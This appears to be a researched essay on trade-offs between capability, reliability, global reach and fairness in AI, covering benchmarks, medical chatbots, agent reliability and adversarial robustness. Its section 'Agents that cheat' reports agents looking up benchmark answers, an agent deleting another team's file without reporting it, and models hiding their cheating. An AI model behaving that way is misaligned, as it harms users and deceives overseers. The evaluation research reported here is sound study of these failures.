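# Whether AI Can Be Powerful, Reliable and Fair Across the World, and What Managing It Involves

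## What the four goals mean and what it is for them to conflict

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce answers, predictions or actions. Older systems mostly did one job, such as sorting post or flagging a doubtful payment. Many newer ones are general-purpose. Developers train a single model on a vast body of text and images, and people use it for tasks the developers never specified. Large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, are the best-known kind. People use them to write software, to translate and to ask about their health. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults said they consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

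People want four things from AI systems: high capability, reliable behaviour, use across the whole world, and fair treatment of everyone affected. Researchers disagree about how far one system can offer all four. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, 2023) summarises a catalogue of ten tensions and other interactions between such aims, including accuracy against robustness and accuracy against fairness, and warns that developers may settle them haphazardly by letting one principle override the others. Researchers disagree partly because "reliable" and "fair" each have several meanings, and a claim that two goals conflict is vague until someone explains how to measure both.

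### Measuring the four goals

Take a medical question-answering system that people in fifty countries use on their phones. A user types in their symptoms, and the system lists possible causes and recommends what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

An AI system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do. Developers usually measure this by average success on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. For example, the benchmark might be a few thousand questions from medical licensing exams, and the score is the percentage the system gets right.

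Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does what people expect in real use, with limited harm when it fails. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the medical system, a failure might be advising a patient to stay at home when doctors agree that the patient needs emergency care. The conditions might be questions that adults type in any of thirty languages over one year. The evidence no longer supports the claim once the conditions change or the developer replaces the model.

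*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four parts that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries already look for: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency is whether a system gives the same outcome each time it runs the same task. The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of many repeated runs in which the system succeeds. It equals 1 when each task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when the system succeeds on exactly half the runs of every task.

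Two versions of the medical system can both be 80% accurate but differ in consistency. Version A answers the same 80 questions in every 100 correctly on every run and always gets the other 20 wrong, so its consistency is 1. Version B has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on each run, so its consistency is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Doctors can find the 20 questions version A gets wrong and warn people not to use it for those topics. They can't do this for version B, because it is equally likely to get any question wrong.

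Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or through an attack. Rabanser and colleagues, who do not consider attacks, measure it by rewording questions and dividing the accuracy on the reworded versions by the accuracy on the originals. Bean and colleagues found an example of the problem this ratio is meant to detect. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

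Predictability depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers test this by sorting answers into bins by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there. A system that attaches 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a nurse decide which answers to check. The system also needs discrimination, meaning that it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

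Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often a system breaks the limits set for it and how bad the results are. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average.

Global reach means that people in all countries and languages can get the system and that it works well for them. The measure of access is the number of people in the fifty countries who can open the system in a language they speak. The measure of quality is accuracy in each language, with most attention to the worst results. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) introduces a medical data set in 20 languages that together represent over seven billion people, about 87% of humanity. A fairly short list of languages can therefore cover most people, but this one still leaves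 out about a billion.

Group fairness means that some measured quantity is equal between groups of people. That quantity could be the error rate, so that the system misses the same share of emergencies among women as among men. It could also be the share of favourable decisions, here perhaps the share of each group that the system refers to a hospital. When the groups differ in their base rate, the share of each group that really has an emergency, equalising one of these quantities can make the other unequal. Fairness also differs from reach, since a system can work in all fifty countries and fail older patients in every one of them. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, adds that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities or poor access to technology.

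### What an average score leaves out

A benchmark score measures capability on the tasks in the benchmark. It does not measure the other three goals, because they concern differences between runs, between harmless and fatal errors, between languages, and between groups of patients, all of which averaging removes.

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, after two bilingual medical experts had reviewed each translation. Two freely downloadable models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-it, had almost the same average accuracy, at 65.0% and 65.3%, so a health ministry that saw only the averages would rate them about equal. *HealMed* also compared six languages that are rich in digital text, including English and Chinese, with three that have less (Thai, Swahili and Zulu). Qwen's accuracy was 26.8 percentage points lower in the second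 group (roughly 47% against 74%), while Gemma's was 9.7 points lower (roughly 59% against 69%).

Part of a measured gap between languages may come from the wording of the test questions. When experts corrected the machine-translated questions, scores in Zulu shifted by an average of 5.8 points, up or down.

### Three kinds of conflict

In a trade-off, people can have more of one goal only by giving up some of another. Trade-offs arise for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

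Some conflicts are logical. An impossibility theorem proves that a set of conditions cannot all hold together under stated assumptions. Suppose that 10% of one group of patients have an emergency and 30% of another. A system that never errs will refer 10% of the first group to hospital and 30% of the second, so it cannot also refer equal shares of both, however much money or ingenuity goes into it. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey such theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and class the best-known fairness theorem as a trade-off, alongside Arrow's theorem on voting. They also found that some theorems are too specific to apply widely, or rest on implicit assumptions. An impossibility theorem is a problem only for people who want all of its conditions to hold. In the hospital case, equal referral is easy to give up, since few people would want it for groups that are not equally ill.

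Other conflicts are technical, meaning that nobody yet knows how to build a system that does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Suppose developers can build three versions of the medical system, and they score each on its average accuracy across all languages and its accuracy in the language it handles worst.

1. 90% on average, 70% in the worst language.
2. 84% on average, 80% in the worst language.
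3. 82% on average, 72% in the worst language.

On these two measures, nobody has a reason to choose option 3, because switching to option 2 gains two points in average accuracy and eight in the worst language. Options 1 and 2 form the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. Only a team at option 1 or 2 has to trade one measure against the other. A better training method can move the frontier. If someone finds one that yields 91% average accuracy and 83% in the worst language, options 1 and 2 will no longer be on it.

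Of the two downloadable models, Gemma is slightly better than Qwen on average and much better on the language gap, which puts Qwen in the place of option 3. But the comparison depends on which measures are on the axes. Qwen is about five points ahead in the six better-resourced languages, and a clinic that works only in those languages could sensibly prefer it. The five proprietary models in *HealMed*, which can't be downloaded, beat both on all of these measures. They had the highest average accuracies of the 14 models and the smallest language gaps, between 1.9 and 5.5 points, so among these models high capability and consistent performance across languages went together. The graph leaves out price and local control, which might change a ministry's choice.

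*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) explains mathematically how a further requirement, such as equal error rates between groups, can reduce a model's accuracy. The models that meet the requirement are a subset of all the models a developer could train, so the best of them can be as accurate as the best overall, but not more accurate. Many different models often come very close to the highest accuracy, and the requirement noticeably reduces accuracy only if none of them meets it.

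The remaining conflicts are economic. The goals are compatible in logic and engineering, but they compete for money, time and attention. Building *HealMed* took two years and 23 physicians and medical experts. The team used an AI model to grade the longer written answers and wanted doctors to check the grading, but doctors are busy, and they checked only samples in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. In Japanese, the grader and the doctors barely agreed, with a concordance of 0.11, where 1 would be perfect. Nobody checked the grading in Swahili and Zulu, where the models' answers had scored worst, though more clinicians' time would have made that possible.

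Money spent on data can also shrink the language gap. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* reports that its small models, trained on the 20-language data set, improved on their starting points by nearly 40% on average, and more than threefold in the best low-resource case.

### Between the model and the outcome

The philosopher Fazelpour argues that a trade-off between fairness and accuracy in a model does not imply the same trade-off in society. A developer may find that every available model that is fairer by some formula is also less accurate. Many writers conclude from such a result that society must give up some accuracy to get fairness, an inference Fazelpour calls "direct correspondence". But people and institutions come between a model and its effects, so a choice that sacrifices one value in the model can serve both in practice.

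One reason is that the measured quantity may be a poor proxy for what people care about. In a well-known American case, developers wanted to find patients with severe health needs and used health care spending as a proxy, but spending was an especially poor guide to need for Black patients. Making such a model fairer may well lower its measured accuracy, which is its accuracy at predicting spending. A better measure of need could improve both fairness and the accuracy that doctors want.

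A model's effects also depend on how people use it. A somewhat less accurate model that a doctor understands may lead to better decisions than a more accurate one that the doctor misreads or distrusts. An update can raise average accuracy and still make the system wrong in cases where users had learned to rely on it. Not all of Fazelpour's examples favour giving up accuracy, however. If a lender meets a fairness target by granting loans that people cannot repay, the defaults damage the borrowers' credit and widen the original gap.

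The trial by Bean and colleagues shows that people using a model can do far worse than the model does alone. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, and randomly assigned them to use one of three LLMs or whatever source they would normally use. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than the group without them. In more than half of a sample of 30 conversations, the person's first message left out information that the model needed. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their answer. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out the missing symptoms. Still, a difference of sixty points is much larger than most of the trade-offs that developers measure between models.

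This supports Fazelpour's premise that a model's properties are a weak guide to results. It does not show that results will be better than the model-level figures suggest, and here they were far worse. He claims that a sacrifice in the model *can* serve both values, but someone has to show that it does in each case. He grants that real value conflicts remain and that a wider view exposes new ones. For example, bringing more people into a decision can improve it but also delay it. His argument is weakest against logical conflicts. If two groups differ in how many emergencies they have, referrals cannot be both error-free and equal, whether a model, a doctor or a whole hospital makes the decision.

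### Two senses of managing

"Managing" AI can mean running a system safely from day to day. Pan and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which engineers define failures, test for them, watch the system in use, trace the causes of any failures, correct them and test again. They treat every change to the model as a repair that needs fresh evidence. For the medical system, managing means having a team that notices when advice in Swahili has got worse since Monday's update and can withdraw the update.

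The word can also mean that society decides which balance of goals to accept. Good monitoring will show that option 1 gives 90% and 70%, and option 2 gives 84% and 80%, but it won't determine which to run. NIST says that analyses can reveal a trade-off and its extent but "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The choice depends on the values at stake, and NIST asks for a resolution that is transparent and justifiable. Speakers of the worst-served language have an obvious reason to want option 2, while most other users may well want option 1. With fifty health ministries and one developer involved, it is not obvious who gets to choose, and that is a question for regulation.

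## Whether greater capability brings greater reliability

A system that gets 99% of single steps right can still fail at most long tasks. An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. To arrange a patient's hospital visit, for example, it might look up records, compare dates, fill in forms and send messages. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent completes 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

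Small gains in reliability per step therefore matter a great deal. An agent with 99.9% success per step would complete 90% of the 100-step tasks. Error correction can achieve the same result without a better agent. If a check after each step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) similarly proves that a perfect verifier limits the build-up of errors in generated text by periodically checking and repairing it. Real checkers miss some errors, however, and a model that checks its own work may well repeat its original mistake.

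Errors also depend on one another. An agent that misreads the patient's date of birth at step 3 will copy the mistake into every later form. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect by checking the factual claims in long answers from open language models. An unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and 1.71 times as likely in one with 8 billion.

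Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the figures support a weaker claim. On one test of long answers, the smallest model's rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had a rate that rose from 11% to about 28%. This was a much larger proportional increase, but the largest model's rate at the end of an answer was still lower than the smallest model's at the start.

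### Reliability measured separately from success

Rabanser and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to measure reliability separately from capability. They divide their four parts of reliability into twelve measures.

| Part | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
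| | Order of actions | Whether runs take them in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change, relative to normal |
| | Wording | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Agreement between confidence and success rate |
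| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations were, scored so that higher is better |

Researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, running code and reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

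Each agent attempted every task five times. An agent that handles a refund correctly on three runs out of five has a success rate (p) of 0.6, so its outcome consistency on that task is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, barely better than a coin toss. To test robustness, the team reworded each instruction five times in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. They also disrupted one tool call in five with time-outs, server errors and similar faults, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An older model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

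Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and compliance improved most. Recent models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, but rewording still hurt several. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

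Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, still listed the same 15 agents in late November 2026, so it leaves out the strongest current models. Its scores can be read more favorably than the headline suggests. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, so the shortfall from a perfect score more than halves between the least and most reliable agents. The four most accurate agents also have the highest outcome consistency, at 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the others. An earlier version of the study understated consistency because an error in the formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed.

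The more favorable interpretation does not extend to discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds on 80% of tasks but scores 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. Its stated confidence is therefore almost no help in deciding which fifth of its work to check. Its Brier score is 0.81. If it had stated 80% confidence in every answer, the squared gap between confidence and outcome would have been 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for each failure. The average would have been 0.16, and its score, which is one minus the average, would have been 0.84.

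Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and one has only 26 tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software. The AI judge makes errors, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. Rabanser and colleagues also switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

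### Small changes in a request

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, looked more closely at wording. They started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions that a program can check, such as a request for a blog post of at least 400 words. For each instruction, they built a set of ten similar prompts by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra requirement, or changing a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passes only if it gets all ten right.

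GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models tested. It scored 95.9% on the original benchmark and about 78% on the stricter test, which requires getting all ten prompts right. That is a relative drop of 18.3%, compared with 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Some drop is expected because ten prompts give a model more chances to fail. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of getting each prompt right, it would get all ten right only 66% of the time. Its higher score suggests that its failures cluster on particular instructions and that a developer could find them.

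The stricter test also changed the ranking. Gemma-3-27B came 17th on ordinary accuracy but 7th when all ten answers had to be right, so a buyer who looked only at the benchmark score would underrate it. The most effective remedy that Dong and colleagues tried was to have a model produce several answers and reject the bad ones, which improves reliability but takes more computing for each final answer. The small Qwen3-4B used this method to overtake Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in the comparison.

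### Longer tasks, at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. On METR's original chart, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

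Few people would give a day's work to an assistant that fails half the time, so the horizon at 80% success also matters, and it is much shorter. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in February 2026, had a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the estimates were about 4 minutes at 50% and 37 seconds at 80%. Both horizons grew more than a hundredfold in three years, so on these tasks, at least, reliability rose with capability.

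The accumulation of errors over more steps doesn't fully explain the gap between the two horizons. If Opus 4.6 had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), or roughly 4 hours 40 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon is less than a quarter of that, so the model must fail some fairly short tasks for reasons other than length.

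METR publishes no time horizon for 99% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates to the success rates that matter most to anyone who wants to leave a system unsupervised.

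The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

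A larger doubt is whether METR-style estimates hold for real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of model capability, not from METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but a 33-fold gap is too large to dismiss. METR's results on work that is harder to check raise the same doubt. In one test described by Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

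### Agents that cheat

An agent can also reach a high score without doing the job. When the Princeton team audited their own tests, they found many cases of agents going straight to websites that host GAIA's answers. They blocked the sites and removed a copy of the answers that the agents could reach on the test machine. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it raises measured capability while making the system less trustworthy.

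*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan, a security company, tests AI agents for cheating in 25 scenarios across 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

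Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a line built for speed and low cost, cheated in 62.8%. These results suggest that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. They also don't show that greater capability prevents cheating, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, the same as its less capable Opus 5.5, and Grok 4.7 cheated in about half. Cheating probably depends more on what each developer rewards in training than on how capable the model is.

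A rate of 0.8% is low for one task, but if that rate held in ordinary work, an agent that did 100 such tasks would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. Results also vary between tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in the summer of 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

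### Why capable models make confident errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) reported that early models often avoided hard questions, while larger ones tended to give plausible wrong answers instead. Those models are now several generations old and calibration has since improved, so the title is a poor description of current models in general, though many still guess when they don't know the answer.

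*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". None of these things exist, so any description of them is wrong. In many cases, larger models and models that reason at length before answering declined to answer less often than smaller ones, but size predicted this poorly. Among six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the share of questions answered as though the thing existed ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1-8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3-12B. Such a small range of sizes can hardly explain a tenfold difference, so training is the more likely cause. The more cautious models also tended to decline more questions about real things, so some of their good results may come from a general reluctance to answer.

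One explanation is that developers reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2025) made this argument, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a training method on it. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores higher than saying "I don't know". If "I don't know" earns c points instead, guessing scores higher only when the chance of being right is above c. With c = 0.8, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

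Changing the points is not enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) handles them badly. In one maze test, the agent could walk to a safe square instead of the goal. With one standard method, it learned to give up on all the mazes at every safe-square reward of 0.3 or more that the team tried. An agent that nearly always gives up has few successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore trained their models to maximise (1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error). The logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to try.

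On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. If the original model attempted every problem, the share of its attempted answers that were right rose from about 21% to about 67%. Reliability improved greatly with very little loss of capability, though the models were small and the same may not hold for the largest ones. The obstacle to reliability here was the scoring, because a benchmark that counts only right answers would still rank the cautious model lower.

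Sometimes the question does not determine the answer. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve, or I(X;Y)/H(Y) in the notation of information theory. For example, if a patient could have any of eight equally likely conditions, there are three bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis. A message from the patient that rules out six conditions resolves two of those bits, so the ceiling is two thirds. No model, however large, can do better than an even guess between the two remaining conditions.

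Majumdar splits the shortfall into a part that more context could remove and a part that can't be removed. A further question or a blood test might settle the diagnosis, but no extra information will identify the single best poem about autumn. Asking the patient the right question is therefore as much a part of the medical system's reliability as knowing medicine. The ceiling applies only to accuracy, so a model that can't tell which of two conditions a patient has can still report its uncertainty.

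Training a model to sound warmer can make it less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the AI's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on these conversations and tested them on factual and medical questions. Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points in the main analysis, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

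The controls make this more convincing. Training two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did little harm and sometimes reduced errors, so the harm came from the warm style rather than from retraining itself. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who checked only those tests would have seen no reason to hold back a model that had become worse at advising distressed people. The five models are now old, and later training methods may be better at making models warm without making them more inclined to agree with users.

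### Whether enough capability would make reliability a separate goal no longer

A model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, and it could correctly report 100% confidence. Some people infer that developers should focus on capability because reliability will follow. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument at perfect accuracy but say it has no practical value below that. Models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy.

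Their reply is correct, but they concede too much. Even a perfect accuracy score wouldn't show that an agent is safe, because success scores usually record only the final result. If an agent changes a customer's booking correctly without checking the customer's identity, the benchmark counts a success, even though skipping that check could let a thief change the booking next time. Gray Swan's agent would also pass such a test, because it did free up the space.

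The objection is partly right, since the most capable models lead on several of the measures above. If progress continued and people kept giving AI the same tasks, many failures would become rare without any special effort. But when an agent can manage an hour's work, people try it on a day's work and stop reading every line it produces. If a better model makes a tenth as many errors per task but its users give it a hundred times as many tasks, the total number of errors rises tenfold, and fewer people are looking for them.

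The improvement has also been uneven in a way that general capability doesn't explain. Calibration and compliance improved noticeably, while discrimination stagnated on open-ended tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for the first two, though the companies don't publish enough about their methods to confirm it. If so, reliability improves where developers target it. But they shouldn't target every aspect of reliability in every product. Consistency, for example, is a poor target for a brainstorming tool, which isn't much use if it offers the same ten ideas each time.

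How reliable a system needs to be depends largely on whether a person checks its work. A programmer can benefit from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, since a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes. If the same system answered patients' questions with no doctor reading the replies, one in ten patients would get a wrong answer. The acceptable rate for the most serious errors is far lower, and may be too low for testing alone to confirm.

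## Whether accuracy conflicts with resistance to manipulation

The failures described so far were mostly accidents. But an attacker searches for inputs that make a system fail, so an error that almost never happens by chance can happen whenever the attacker wants.

Researchers have studied this problem closely in image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "harmless mole" and "melanoma". Changing the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each picture within a set limit. The usual defence is adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the small change to a picture that most increases the model's error and trains the model on the altered picture. This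 makes models much more robust but usually lowers their standard accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is inevitable.

### An example in which the goals must conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very resistant to manipulation. To apply the task to the mole pictures, suppose each picture contains a sturdy clue, with a value of +1 or −1, that points to the right diagnosis 95% of the time. It also contains 10,000 faint clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for melanoma and −0.03 for a harmless mole.

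A single faint clue is barely better than a coin toss. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right diagnosis 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can shift every number by 0.06, the faint clues in a melanoma picture will look exactly like those of a harmless mole, and their average will be wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the sturdy clue.

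Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), where p is how often the sturdy clue is right. When p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the sturdy clue has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

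The proof depends on the 5% of pictures in which the sturdy clue is wrong. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of all pictures, so it must get at least four fifths of that 5% right. It can do this only by following the faint clues when they conflict with the sturdy one. The attacker then reverses the faint clues in every picture. The sturdy clue is still right in 95% of them, but the classifier rejects it at least four times in five, so its accuracy falls to at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

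Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error rate under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across the boundary between classes. In the paper's example, the inputs are points on a line, cut into strips as wide as the attacker's limit, and the correct label alternates from strip to strip. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't change its answer, so its robust error is 50%.

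Zhang and colleagues based a training method, TRADES, on this split. It adds a penalty for answers that change under attack. Developers choose the size of the penalty, which determines how much standard accuracy they risk for robustness. TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where a set of earlier defences had reached at most 47%.

### Whether real pictures resemble the example

In both constructed tasks, an attacker can make an input look like a member of the other class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of real pictures. In four standard data sets, they measured the distance from each picture to the nearest one of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the closest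 such pair was 0.21 apart, while researchers usually limit attackers to changes of 0.031. After they removed a few duplicate or very noisy pictures, the separation in every data set was at least three times the attacker's limit.

They then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust when the classes are separated. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each picture to the nearest class. A picture starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still closer to its own class. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem does not apply here, because the random numbers in their example overlap between classes.

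But building this classifier requires knowing where every possible picture of a cat or a lorry lies, and a developer has only a sample. In the team's tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the most robust version of TRADES gave 84.5% and 48.6%. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training, a common way to help models generalise, raised these to 84.7% and 52.3%, still far from what the theorem allows.

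*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) offers an explanation for the shortfall. Suppose the right label depends on 30 large yes-or-no features through some arbitrary rule, and one tiny feature also reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can always be right by reading the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase that feature. A robust classifier must learn the rule, which is a table with 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion. A million training examples would fill in about 0.1% of the table, and the classifier would have to guess the rest. A perfect robust classifier exists, but the data needed to learn it grows exponentially with the number of features.

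Prach and Lampert also found that more training data reliably improved robustness on real pictures, including those in the CIFAR-10 dataset. For such pictures, the conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore seems technical and economic rather than logical.

### The measured cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design and 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any design. Across all four tests, the average gap between models of similar design ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points. About half of these comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

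The gap has narrowed. The robust ImageNet models published in 2019 were on average 25 points behind the best ordinary model of that year, and those published in 2024 were about 14 points behind. One robust model scored 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart, although Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from an older training recipe. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024.

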